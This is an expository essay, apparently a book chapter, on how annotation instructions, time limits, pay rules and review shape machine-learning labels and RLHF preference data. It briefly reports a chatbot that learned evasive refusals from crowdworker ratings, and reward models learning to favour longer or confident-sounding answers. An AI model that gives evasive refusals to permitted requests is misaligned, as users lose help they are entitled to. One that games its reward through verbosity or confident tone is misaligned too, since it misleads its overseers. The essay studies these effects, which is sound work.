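For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli and colleagues watched annotators deal with such cases at two companies in the summer of 2019. The Buenos Aires office employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighborhoods, and paid them $1.70 an hour. The company in Sofia had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East. It paid the freelancers by the picture or sometimes by the annotation. The 24 interviews also included managers of annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff of a computer vision company in Berlin.

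In one project in Sofia, annotators labeled photographs of damaged cars for a Spanish client. They chose the damaged part from a list, drew a polygon around the damage, and classified its type and severity. Eva, the annotation company's founder, believed the client was building an app for insurance claims. Ali, who briefed the annotators and checked their work, did not know what the labels were for and had not asked, because the client's step-by-step instructions normally contained all he needed. If the polygons were poor or the annotators' labels differed visibly, he called the annotators into the office and worked through the task with them.

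These sessions probably made the labels more consistent. But the annotators were learning Ali's interpretation of a document whose purpose he didn't know. He paid close attention to the outlines, which would be right for software that measures the damaged area. If the client mainly wanted to estimate repair costs, he perhaps should have spent more of that time on the severity grades.

The team in Buenos Aires had the opposite problem, because a potential client gave it no categories. The client, a large local corporation, had given the same trial job to several companies and planned to hire the best. The job was to count and classify the vehicles entering a gas station on video. The annotators began by only counting, lost track within minutes, and agreed on five categories: cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. Then they added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and wondered whether an SUV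 was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category.

Nati, the quality analyst, said the team tried to guess what the client would value most. This was a sensible way to win a contract, but it didn't help them decide what to do about SUVs. A client interested in fuel sales might want vehicles sorted by tank size, while one planning a car wash might care about height. The team was free to choose its categories but had no information to base the choice on, which worried several members. Elisabeth, a reviewer, said they weren't used to such ambiguity.

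The instructions seem most likely to have gone wrong in the third project, again in Sofia, though the annotators found it easy. A local computer vision company wanted labels for faces in pictures like those on a typical phone. Its emailed instructions listed two sexes, age bands with limits at 2, 16 and 65, and seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". When the researcher asked how anyone could tell whether a person was over 65, Ali zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and said everything was clear. He also said nobody had asked him a question about the project.

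The list mixes nationalities with much broader groups and has no category for people from the Middle East, where the annotators came from. The annotators must either have seen no Middle Eastern faces or have put them in another category. A project manager who took fewer questions as a sign of clearer instructions would have rated this project the best of the three. The apparent lack of questions may partly reflect the interviews, since many of the Sofia annotators spoke limited English and gave simple answers. But Anna, an intern who was assessing the company's social impact, had also never heard the workers ask about such categories, and she thought clients preferred a company that "doesn't ask too many questions".

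When annotators in Buenos Aires had doubts, Elisabeth said, they usually took them to a reviewer, who passed them on to the team leader, then the quality analysts and finally the client. She remembered an earlier project in which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client told the team it was all wrong. She concluded that she had been mistaken. Eva said her company usually obeyed the client because the client's interpretation was normally the one that made sense.

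Miceli and colleagues interpret this as an exercise of power in which annotators come to see the client's categories as natural and the client as the person entitled to set them. Some of it has a more ordinary explanation. The client knows what the product is for, so asking the client is often the best way to settle a doubt, and annotators who worked to short deadlines said that clear instructions and fewer categories made their job easier. But when an annotator and a client disagree, the annotator always changes the label, and nobody records that the guideline may have been at fault.

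The fieldwork is good evidence of how the two companies handled instructions. It can't show how many labels changed as a result, because the researchers did not compare the labels with any independent standard. They also did not interview any of the clients behind the three projects. The company in Berlin commissions labels, but from other firms.

### What annotators in Latin America received

Miceli continued this research with Julian Posada. This time they analyzed 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews, mostly with annotators on three platforms operating in Venezuela and at an annotation firm in Argentina. The firm appears to be the Buenos Aires company from the 2020 study, and both studies include Eva's remarks, so they share some evidence.

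Many of the categories came from the United States. In one task, annotators assigned faces to "White", "African American", "Latinx or Hispanic", "Asian" or "Indian", and could choose "Ambiguous" only if they could not identify the person's race. This made little sense to many of the Latin American annotators, who were used to thinking about race differently. "Foreign language" meant any language except English, and the examples of mail trucks were all from the US Postal Service. Yolima, who labeled pictures of homes, made most of her mistakes on pictures of bathrooms, where the client classified what she would call a shower as something else.

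Some of these choices are reasonable. A company that plans to sell driverless cars only in the United States has little reason to account for Venezuelan mail trucks, and annotators unfamiliar with American bathrooms need more pictures in their instructions. The hate-speech tasks are harder to defend. Their instructions defined hate speech as an attack based on a "protected attribute", a category from US law that leaves out, for example, economic class. Gonzalo, an annotator, said a sentence like "kick the latinos out" would not count as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. In another task, the client told annotators not to label a type of image as racist, though Miceli and Posada considered it clearly antisemitic.

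A client that only wants to avoid lawsuits might be satisfied with a legal definition. If it also wants people to feel safe on its site, the legal definition is a misspecification, and annotators like Gonzalo are most likely to notice. But annotators on the platforms generally had no way to tell the client. Only one of the three platforms had tasks with room for substantial comments. Many instructions also warned that the client would ban and not pay annotators who gave inaccurate answers, and "accurate" meant the answer the client expected.

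Leftover categories caused another kind of confusion. One client asked annotators to label boxes meant to contain faces as "Male", "Female" or "Other". The client defined "Other" as a box with no face in it, but people who later used the dataset might think it meant people who are neither male nor female. A researcher could then count misplaced boxes as nonbinary people.

Annotators also wrote their own instructions. Most of those interviewed had limited English, so members of online groups produced Spanish guides with translations, examples, and advice on how to keep a high accuracy score and avoid a ban. These guides probably prevented many misunderstandings. But an annotator may be following a guide that the client has never seen, written by someone mainly concerned with which answers the platform accepts. In that case, the client won't find out why the labels look strange by checking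 its own guidelines.

Miceli and Posada found their platform workers through these online groups, so their sample may include more users of the guides than a random sample would. They describe recurring patterns but don't count how many of the 210 documents had each fault. The examples show what clients ask for and why annotators comply, but not how common the worst instructions are.

### Whose views end up in the labels

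Both studies argue against the common view in machine learning that biased labels come mainly from biased annotators. On that view, clients should select annotators carefully, give them less room for judgment and correct for their prejudices. But if clients impose the labels' meanings, these measures might make the labels worse by removing the people who could object.

There is good evidence that annotators' own views affect their labels. Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, had people of different ethnicities and sexes label the same set of faces, and found that the labelers' demographics affected both their subjective impressions and the boxes they drew. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate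 anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The client's categories can't explain such differences, because everyone in the study had the same ones.

The best evidence on the other side is that annotators with strong views often can't apply them when they label. Gonzalo disagreed with the definition of hate speech but expected the client to mark his own reading as wrong. At the annotation companies, reviewers correct labels that don't match what the client wants. Clients also decide who gets to be an annotator, and *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) criticizes them for relying on unexamined assumptions about workers' identities and abilities, and on improvised qualification tests.

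Both findings could be right, because the two groups of researchers have mostly studied different situations. In experiments on annotator bias, annotators tend to give a personal judgment, such as how toxic a post is, with little instruction and nobody to correct their answers. The fieldwork took place in companies and on platforms that had detailed rules and penalized departures from them. Annotators' own views probably matter more in the experiments, and the client's views more in the fieldwork.

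Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, come close to this position. They interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of annotation firms who collect and label pictures of people by characteristics such as demographic group or clothing. The workers brought their own perspectives on identity to both tasks, which led to unintended social biases when the clients' instructions did not address the issue. In such cases, clients are responsible for the gap in the instructions, and annotators fill it with what they know. This fits the face project in Sofia, where the client supplied the seven ethnicities and the annotators had to decide what each one looked like.

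An earlier experiment suggests that labels depend heavily on what the client tells annotators. For *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues told some annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English, and those annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A sentence of context reduced the problem without the need to replace anyone, although a developer who saw only the original labels might have blamed the annotators' prejudice, with some reason.

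More detailed rules can also hide wrong labels by making annotators agree. Suppose a client wants to catch posts that drive people off its site, and 45 of 100 posts are of that kind. With a vague definition of "hateful", one group of annotators marks 30 of the 100 posts and another marks 50. The client then adds a rule that only attacks on legally protected groups count, and both groups mark the same 20. A manager would see this agreement as a great improvement, but at least 25 of the posts the client wanted to catch now have the wrong label. When the groups disagreed, the client could at least see that something needed a decision.

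To measure how much the annotators and the instructions each affect the labels, researchers would have to give several groups of annotators several versions of the instructions for the same items. They could then see whether labels change more between groups or between versions. The answer would probably differ by task, and it would be more useful to a client than a general verdict on whether annotators are biased.

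### Changing only the layout

Clients make some choices without thinking of them as instructions. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned annotators to one of five designs for labeling tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. In one design, annotators answered the hate speech and offensive language questions on the same screen. In two others, they answered them on separate screens, in either order. In the last two, they answered one question for all their tweets before starting on the other.

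The share of tweets that annotators marked as hateful or offensive differed considerably between the designs. The researchers then trained a language model on each of the five sets of labels, and the models differed in accuracy and in their predictions for the same tweets. Because annotators were assigned to designs at random, their backgrounds are unlikely to explain these differences. This is also one of the few studies to trace how a choice about instructions affected a model's behavior, although the model was small by current standards and the task was simple.

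None of the designs was obviously correct. A person who has just decided that a tweet isn't hate speech may be more willing to call it offensive to compensate, or may want to get to the next tweet. The experiment doesn't establish which happens. But a team that tries only one layout won't find out that another would have produced a different model.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, also had the same data, in this case chatbot answers, labeled several times, sometimes by people and sometimes by language models. In one format annotators rated each answer separately, and in the other they chose the better of two. Overall agreement was about the same in both, and there was no sign that choosing between answers gave better data. But the labels for individual items changed, and very few items were ambiguous in every version. So an item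 that looks inherently difficult may be difficult only in the format the developers chose.

### What "helpful" and "harmless" leave open

Chatbot developers find guidelines harder to write because they can't list every topic a chatbot might have to discuss. Some have let annotators define much of what the categories mean. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) explain that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. This was defensible because they were testing a training method, but the annotators' interpretations still became part of the reward signal.

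One result was a chatbot that avoided difficult subjects. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, reports that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. A refusal is nearly always a safe choice for an annotator who wants the less harmful of two answers. The developers would have preferred a chatbot that engaged with the request and explained its objections, but the word "harmless" did not distinguish this from evasion. The distortion clearly entered through the wording, which the annotators followed, and the developers noticed it only when they saw how the trained model behaved.

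Adding more principles doesn't remove the need for judgment. If someone asks how to get into a locked car, the most helpful answer gives instructions, but a cautious annotator may prefer one that first asks whose car it is. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues call annotators' latitude in choosing between answers "alignment discretion". Annotators have to use it when principles conflict or when none favors either answer. Their choices in conflicts show which principles they put first, even if the developers never ranked them.

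The researchers measured this in datasets that developers use for safety training, and found a good deal of discretion that nobody had accounted for. Models trained on the data also applied the principles in their own ways, which did not always match the human annotators' ways. A developer can therefore publish an accurate list of principles and still not know how its chatbot will choose between them.

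### From rankings to rubrics

Many developers now use rubrics to make these choices explicit. A rubric lists separate criteria for a good answer, each worth some number of points, and a person or a model decides which ones the answer meets. For example, a rubric for "How do I tell my sister I'm moving out?", the question from the introduction to RLHF, could have four criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A: short and warm | Answer B: stiff but thorough |
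| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offers words the user could say | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Suggests a good time to talk | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions shared costs | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Advises against blaming the sister | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 10 |

B wins easily. If the rubric's author then adds five points for sounding like something a person would really say, and only A earns them, A gets 11 out of 15 and B gets 10, so training would now favor A. Annotators ranking A and B would each have weighed warmth against thoroughness themselves, but a rubric's author sets that balance once for everyone, and any quality the author forgets adds nothing to the score.

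OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models answer medical questions, shows how much writing this can take. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, which draw on the work of 262 physicians. A criterion can carry negative points, such as for dangerous advice. Most criteria apply to a particular conversation, so the physicians didn't need a single definition of a good medical answer. They had far more say over what the labels meant than the annotators in Sofia did, though they still had to decide how many points to give a clear warning compared with a complete explanation.

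Rubrics make some faults easier to find. A reader can see that the first version of the invented rubric has no criterion for warmth, whereas it would take a statistical analysis to work out from rankings what the annotators had valued. But developers often have a language model do the grading, as OpenAI did for *HealthBench*. The model will apply a vague criterion as readily as a clear one, so the rubric's author doesn't get the questions that a puzzled annotator might have asked.

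## Labeling under time limits, pay rules and review

Annotators who are unsure about an item don't always ask, even when someone could answer them. In the summer of 2022, at an Indian office that matches products for price comparisons, an annotator called Teju could not tell whether an item was a movie or a video game. Her colleagues read the description and weren't sure either. One told her to skip it, because their managers would call a meeting and lecture them if their accuracy dropped.

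*Making Data Work Count* describes this scene. The instructions may have been clear about movies and games, but the item dropped out of the dataset because of how the company scored its staff. Time limits, pay and secrecy can also change what a label records, and reading the guidelines would not reveal these effects.

### Setting the pace

*Making Data Work Count* draws on 160 hours that one researcher spent at two offices between June and August 2022. Before a new type of task begins there, annotators work through a sample, and managers use the average speed to set a target for the client to approve. On one mapping project, the team arrived at 50 tasks an hour, but the client expected 60 to 70, which would cut the time for each task from 72 seconds to between 51 and 60. Managers could object, but their own bosses were hoping for more work from the same clients. One client had a team of five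 in 2012 and more than 1,500 annotators ten years later.

Annotators complete the sample in about an hour, so it doesn't measure tiredness. Kantha, a senior manager, said that people who do the same task every day can't keep up the speed of the first hour.

Between December 2020 and July 2021, Wang and colleagues interviewed Indian annotators who mostly labeled images for self-driving cars. Their companies commonly raised the target as soon as most staff could meet it. One annotator remembered daily targets of 30 images, then 40, 50 and 65. In an eight-hour day, that cuts the time per image from 16 minutes to just over seven. The quality checkers had to check 250 images a day, which leaves less than two minutes per image.

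Some of this speed came from skill. One annotator spent two weeks working out all the keyboard shortcuts in his software, which made him much faster. But the targets didn't depend on how hard the task was. Annotators had the same target for drawing boxes around objects as for semantic segmentation, which requires assigning every part of a picture to a category such as road or tree.

It is easier to see what a hurried rater would leave out when the task is rating chatbot answers. The Google raters who spoke to the Guardian in 2025 worked for a contractor, GlobalLogic, which pays generalists from $16 an hour. Most of its more specialized raters live in the United States. One rater, whose time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response.

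Suppose she compares two such responses, each with ten factual claims, and reads 250 words a minute. Reading them takes four minutes, which leaves 78 seconds to check each claim under the old limit and 33 under the new one. Thirty-three seconds is often too short to find and read a source, but she can still see at a glance which response has citations and sounds confident.

If raters fall back on such cues, a shorter limit can reverse what the reward model learns. For example, raters might compare plain, accurate answers with inaccurate ones that have impressive citations, choosing the accurate answer when they check and the one with citations when they don't. If they check 80% of the pairs, they choose the accurate answer 80% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it higher. If they check 40%, they choose the inaccurate answer 60% of the time, and the reward model learns to score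 that one higher. Collecting more ratings under the same limit wouldn't help. The percentages are invented, and real raters will be less consistent, but the reversal requires only that most pairs go unchecked.

Other GlobalLogic workers described similar pressure. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined in fall 2024, said her leaders first told her that quality mattered more than quantity. Two months later a supervisor asked her to "just get the numbers done". One of her tasks was to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she had no expertise in.

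*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union that campaigns for these workers, suggests that such complaints are common among American data workers. It draws on a survey of 160 workers and interviews with 15. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. At least one interviewee also rated Google products, so the report may overlap with the Guardian's. The percentages measure workers' views of their conditions, which are weak evidence of how many ratings were wrong.

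### Predicting the reviewer

At the offices studied in *Making Data Work Count*, the company recorded an error against the annotator whenever a checker changed a label. It then rated each annotator's performance from 1 to 4 based on the resulting accuracy rate, speed and a "goodwill" score, which covered things like compliance and taking few unplanned days off.

By this measure, an annotator is accurate if checkers seldom correct their labels. Annotators who label well usually meet that standard, but sometimes a label they think is wrong is less likely to be corrected. For example, an annotator may be 80% sure that a patch beside a road is grass, but know that the checker calls such patches gravel seven times out of ten. The annotator is then less likely to be corrected for answering "gravel". If they give that answer and the checker agrees, the client gets a label that two people appear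 to support, although one of them thinks it is wrong.

The companies that Wang and colleagues studied had up to three rounds of checking. One checker reviewed every label from four or five annotators, a senior checker sampled the results, and a project manager did a final check. By then the accuracy rate was usually about 98%, and some companies wanted no errors at all. But this rate measures whether labels match the checkers' idea of the right answer, which may be wrong. One annotator said that using the label for objects that fit no category didn't mean the label was right, only that it met "the criteria from the client".

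Annotators sometimes learned those criteria by having work rejected. A client sent back one annotator's images of roadside grass because the labels didn't separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction the original guideline didn't mention. Images that have to be redone don't count toward the day's target, so annotators benefit from guessing such preferences in advance.

Workers probably feel more pressure to guess where clients can refuse to pay, as on the Latin American platforms. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, describes workers in poorer countries who suppress their own cultural knowledge and try to work out "what the requester wants".

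A rater may also have to satisfy another rater. When two GlobalLogic raters disagreed about a response, they met to settle it, and one worker told the Guardian that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other". This is one worker's account, and such meetings can also reveal real mistakes. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told the newspaper that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the decision. However the raters reach agreement, the client sees only two matching ratings.

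### What gets paid for

Skipping ambiguous pairs, as Teju's colleague advised, changes which items end up in a dataset. If 100 of 1,000 product pairs are ambiguous and annotators skip them all, the model trains on the 900 easier ones. If engineers also take their test set from those easier pairs, the model will look better than it is. The skipped pairs could be very useful if someone collected them and asked the client how to label them, but an annotator worried about a score has no reason to raise them.

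Google adopted the opposite rule in December 2024, according to a TechCrunch report cited by the Guardian. It told contractors working on Gemini that they could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. This keeps difficult prompts in the data, but some of the ratings then come from people who can judge little except the writing. The notes would help only if someone used them to discount those ratings. One rater had recently had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, subjects he said he had "no knowledge" of.

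Counting work by the item also makes cooperation look unproductive. In *Making Data Work Count*, annotators checked bills for an automated shop with no cashiers. When an adult came in with three children who kept grabbing things, three or four annotators worked on the bill together, each following one child through the video. This was a sensible way to get the bill right, but the company's records allowed for only one annotator per task.

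Payment has a subtler effect when annotators write questions for a model. A client may want only questions the model gets wrong, because it learns little from the others. One of the GlobalLogic raters sometimes had to try to stump the model. Suppose a company pays for a question only if the model's answer differs from the writer's, and honest writers make a mistake in 50 of every 1,000 answers. The model's answer will nearly always differ from the writer's on those 50, whether or not the model is right, so the company will pay for nearly all of them.

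| Share of questions the model answers correctly | Paid questions with a correct answer key | Paid questions with a wrong key | Share of paid questions with a wrong key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The writers are equally careful in every row, but as the model improves, the rule pays for fewer of the good questions and keeps paying for those with wrong answer keys. If the developer trains on these questions, the model loses reward for correct answers. An independent checker who doesn't know the writer's answers would catch many of the errors, but the company has to pay for the check. Writers may also notice that vague questions earn money more reliably than hard ones.

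### Working without knowing the purpose

The annotator who had trouble with the dry grass also thought the distinction was sometimes pointless. He said a self-driving car keeps at least 30 centimeters away from any object it detects, so when there is a fence beside the road, it doesn't matter whether the ground behind it is grass or gravel. According to Wang and colleagues, the people above him dismissed this as laziness. He may have been wrong, since the client could have had another use for the labels, but he could raise the question only because he knew what the labels were for.

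One of Google's raters, who had worked on five projects, told the Guardian that raters usually got as little information as possible and had no idea how anyone would use their work. She also said the guidelines changed too fast for raters to apply them consistently.

New guidelines from April 2025 show why a rule's purpose matters. They said that repeating hate speech was not a safety violation as long as the model had not introduced it. Google said that its policies on hate speech had not changed, but in December 2024 it had added an exception for cases where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, such as education or art. There is a good case for allowing repetition, since a chatbot can hardly explain why a message is racist without quoting it. But a rater who doesn't know the reason for the rule can only check whether the user wrote the hate speech first, and would give the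 same safety rating to a response that repeats it to explain it and one that repeats it to join in.

Annotators in Madagascar had more information to work with. Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli interviewed 26 data workers and eight employees of French start-ups, mostly in 2021, for *The problem with annotation. Human labour and outsourcing between France and Madagascar* (2023). One start-up sold shops a system for detecting theft. The annotators watched clips of six to eight seconds, labeled what the shoppers were doing, and knew that shop staff would get an alert. When they reported seeing people hide products in their clothes, which no label covered, the client added a label.

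The other start-up made a canteen checkout that recognizes food on a tray. Its chief executive said that the first instructions are always missing something, so the start-up updates them and asks the annotators to redo the work. The start-up and the annotators discussed difficult cases by chat. This is much closer to how a team would find a bad instruction. However, the researchers reached the annotation company through the start-up, which may have made workers more careful about what they said. The chief executive also called annotation a low-value task that he didn't want to keep second-guessing once it worked.

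Clients have some good reasons for secrecy. They may be working on an unreleased product, and a rater who knew which answer came from the client's new model might favor it. But a company can hide which model wrote an answer and still tell the rater who will read the answer. Of the twelve machine-learning practitioners in Wang and colleagues' study, only one worked for a company that told annotators how their labels had improved the model. Most knew little about who the annotators were or how they worked, although only two thought contact with them was unnecessary.

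### OpenAI's contract raters

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published two reports on the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, based on leaked documents and interviews with contractors. The first, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), describes a project in which hundreds of raters read real users' conversations, summarize what they think each user wants, and then rate and critique several possible responses. According to one guide, an excellent response shows an understanding of the user's intent and is accurate, helpful, clear, natural and "appropriately warm". The raters also look out for flattery and for responses in which ChatGPT presents itself as if it were a person.

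The user isn't there to say what they meant, so each rating depends on the rater's guess. The written summary helps because a reviewer can compare it with the conversation and see whether the rater misunderstood the request, which a ranking alone wouldn't show.

A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for using AI to do their work. According to an internal document, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor said that "tons" in a group of thousands had been caught. Another, who felt no joy in the job and "just needed a little boost", admitted to using AI. This contractor shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

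Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, says that it hires experts for their judgment, that its contracts forbid them to use language models on projects, and that it removes anyone it catches doing so. This policy seems fair, because when a rater passes the task to a chatbot, the developer pays for a person's opinion and gets a model's, which it could have bought more cheaply itself. Developers sometimes use models as graders on purpose, and annotation companies are automating too. An article from FES, a German political foundation, about an annotator in rural northwestern China mentions a tool from the company Sama that is meant to reduce human effort by 80%. But a developer who knows that a label came from a model can check it against human ratings or give it less weight.

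Reviewers have to catch the cheating without software. Their instructions call AI detectors unreliable and forbid them to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They look for repeated words, frequent em dashes and very fast work, and they must not tell raters what made them suspicious, since that would help raters hide it. These signs are better for detecting comments written by a chatbot than ratings chosen by one. A rater who asks a chatbot which response is better but writes the comment alone leaves few traces. The signs also give honest raters a reason to avoid em dashes.

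Cox also spoke to a contractor for several AI companies who either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating the same prompts. That is probably right if few people do it. Suppose careful raters pick the better response 90% of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the group as a whole still picks the better response 86% of the time. If one in ten always picks the worse response, the figure is 81%.

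Raters who all use the same chatbot could do more damage than the saboteurs. On pairs where people are evenly split, if one rater in ten follows a chatbot that always prefers the longer response, longer responses will win 55% of the time. That change is smaller than the one the saboteurs cause, but it favors length in every such pair, so a model can get more reward by writing longer responses.

### How much of this reaches the model

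*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calculates how a small shift shared by raters under strain affects preference data. Raters may be under strain after hours of reading distressing material, for instance. If a fraction *f* of ratings come from such raters, and strain raises their chance of preferring a certain type of response by *δ*, the overall chance rises by *f* × *δ*. If 20% of ratings come from these raters and the shift is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47.

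In the usual preference formula, this gives the favored type of response an advantage of about 0.12 points of reward. The effect on the chatbot depends on *λ*, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the favored response by e^(0.12/*λ*). The odds rise by 13% if *λ* is 1, which few users would notice, but more than triple if *λ* is 0.1.

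Hiring more raters doesn't remove the shift, because it doesn't change the average, and it may not add much information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200 who share working conditions. If the correlation between ratings within a group is just 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators, so the example is only an illustration.

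Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis. Most of the evidence that annotators work under psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. They suspect that strained raters favor responses that immediately validate the user's feelings, and they predict that this preference would grow with exposure to distressing content. Testing that prediction would require a company's records of individual raters. They also acknowledge that a developer might have wanted its chatbot to be emotional. The same arithmetic would apply to a 15-minute limit, but someone would still have to measure how much the limit changes people's choices.

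Google told the Guardian that its raters' scores are one of many aggregated measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a rushed rating would not enter the reward signal, though it could still mislead people who rely on those measures. One rater said that he and his colleagues weren't really surprised when Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza in 2024, which suggests that they had seen bad answers before, but he did not connect the glue suggestion to time pressure.

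Clients can also argue that limits and monitoring make labels better. At the Indian offices, a team leader could learn from a low hourly count that the software was slow or that someone had a question. One practitioner interviewed by Wang and colleagues hid test items among ordinary tasks to find struggling annotators. Human checkers caught faults that a script missed, such as boxes that moved out of place shortly before the annotation software crashed. Some products also depend on speed. The annotators in Madagascar had less than a minute to spot a theft because the alert was useless once the thief had left.

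A time limit also lets a client buy more ratings for the same money. One 30-minute rating costs as much as three 10-minute ones. If the slow rating is right 80% of the time and each quick one is right 75% of the time, a majority of the three quick ratings is right about 84% of the time. The majority is more accurate than the slow rating as long as each quick rating is right more than about 71% of the time. This assumes the raters make mistakes independently. If they all fall for the same confident tone, the majority is no better than a single quick rating.

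Clients also differ in how much they need to save on annotation. In the Madagascar study, annotation made up between 1% and 5% of the cost of an AI project, so a start-up could double the time for every label and add at most 5% to the project's cost. A chatbot developer that pays thousands of specialists has a stronger reason to limit labeling time.

An experiment could settle much of this. A developer would randomly give raters 15 or 30 minutes to judge the same pairs of answers, some with known factual errors, and separately vary whether it paid them by the hour or by the task. It could then train a reward model on each set of ratings, as Kern and colleagues did with the labels from their different screen layouts. A contractor that has already shortened its timer can do a simpler version by asking new raters to judge a sample of the old pairs under the new limit. This comparison would be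 less reliable than random assignment because the raters would be different people, but it would take only a few days and could be done before anyone trained a model on the faster ratings.

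## Turning disagreement among annotators into one answer

Even annotators with plenty of time sometimes give the same item different labels, and most training methods need one label per item. Projects usually deal with this by having several people label each item and calculating how often they agree. They then take the majority's answer or ask an expert to decide. Many also discard the items that caused the most disagreement, along with the work of annotators who often differ from everyone else.

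*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) says that several labels are usually collected for each item because spam and inconsistent answers are common. Voting handles these well as long as annotators make their mistakes independently. But some items mislead most people. If each annotator has a 40% chance of getting an item right, the majority of five has a 32% chance, so voting is less accurate than using a single annotator.

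Discarding annotators is riskier. Suppose eight out of ten annotators find a set of comments acceptable and the same two always object. Removing those two raises agreement to 100%, whether they were careless or were the only ones who knew what a slang word meant.

### Measuring agreement

The percentage of items on which two annotators agree can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other.

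| | Ben: toxic | Ben: not toxic | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana: toxic | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ana: not toxic | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 comments, which sounds good. But each of them calls 90% of comments "not toxic", so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. Both would say "toxic" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and "not toxic" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) compares the actual agreement, *p*ₒ, with this chance agreement, *p*ₑ:

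κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Ana and Ben's kappa is only 0.44 because they agreed on just five of the 15 comments that at least one of them called toxic. If they had agreed on 90 comments but each had called half of all the comments toxic, their kappa would be 0.8. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and ratings on a scale.

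The formula for kappa doesn't include the right answer, so if the guidelines classify polite contempt as non-toxic, Ana and Ben can reach a kappa of 1 and still mislabel every contemptuous comment. Agreement may also rise when annotators check a model's proposed labels. *The Consensus Trap* reports that people are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree, and two people who confirm the same wrong suggestion count as agreeing.

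Kappa measures how consistent the annotators are with each other. A low kappa could mean that they were careless, that the guidelines are unclear, or that people really see the question differently.

### Error or information

Treating disagreement as error is most justified when an item has a right answer that annotators can find. If two people count the cars in a photograph and get seven and eight, at least one has miscounted, and a model has nothing to learn from the mistake. A product may also need a single decision. For example, a website has to either leave a comment up or take it down.

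*The Consensus Trap* argues for treating disagreement as information. It criticizes what it calls the "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which developers treat annotators as faulty instruments that all measure one true value. One study it reviews found that people flag hate speech more readily when it is aimed at their own race. If they recognize insults that other people miss, a majority vote can discard the best-informed answers. Suppose a fifth of annotators belong to the group an insult targets, and they all call it hateful while nobody else does. A majority of five randomly chosen annotators would call it hateful only about 6% of the time. If the project instead recorded the share of annotators who called it hateful, the average would be 20%, and if it also recorded who they were, it could find out why they disagreed with the rest.

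Some disagreement depends on who is rating. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected ratings of how harmful various prompts were and found that predictions tailored to individual raters were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus. The raters were all in the United States and rated English prompts rather than a chatbot's answers, so the result doesn't show how much the same approach would improve a chatbot.

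*The Consensus Trap* seems right about hate speech, but its criticism of ground truth is too broad to apply to the cars. Voting suits tasks such as counting objects or transcribing speech, but it is better to record the full distribution of answers for judgments about offensiveness, tone or political bias. Benchmark developers are also split on this. Many other tasks are harder to classify, and *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* warns against assuming that only "subjective" tasks produce meaningful disagreement.

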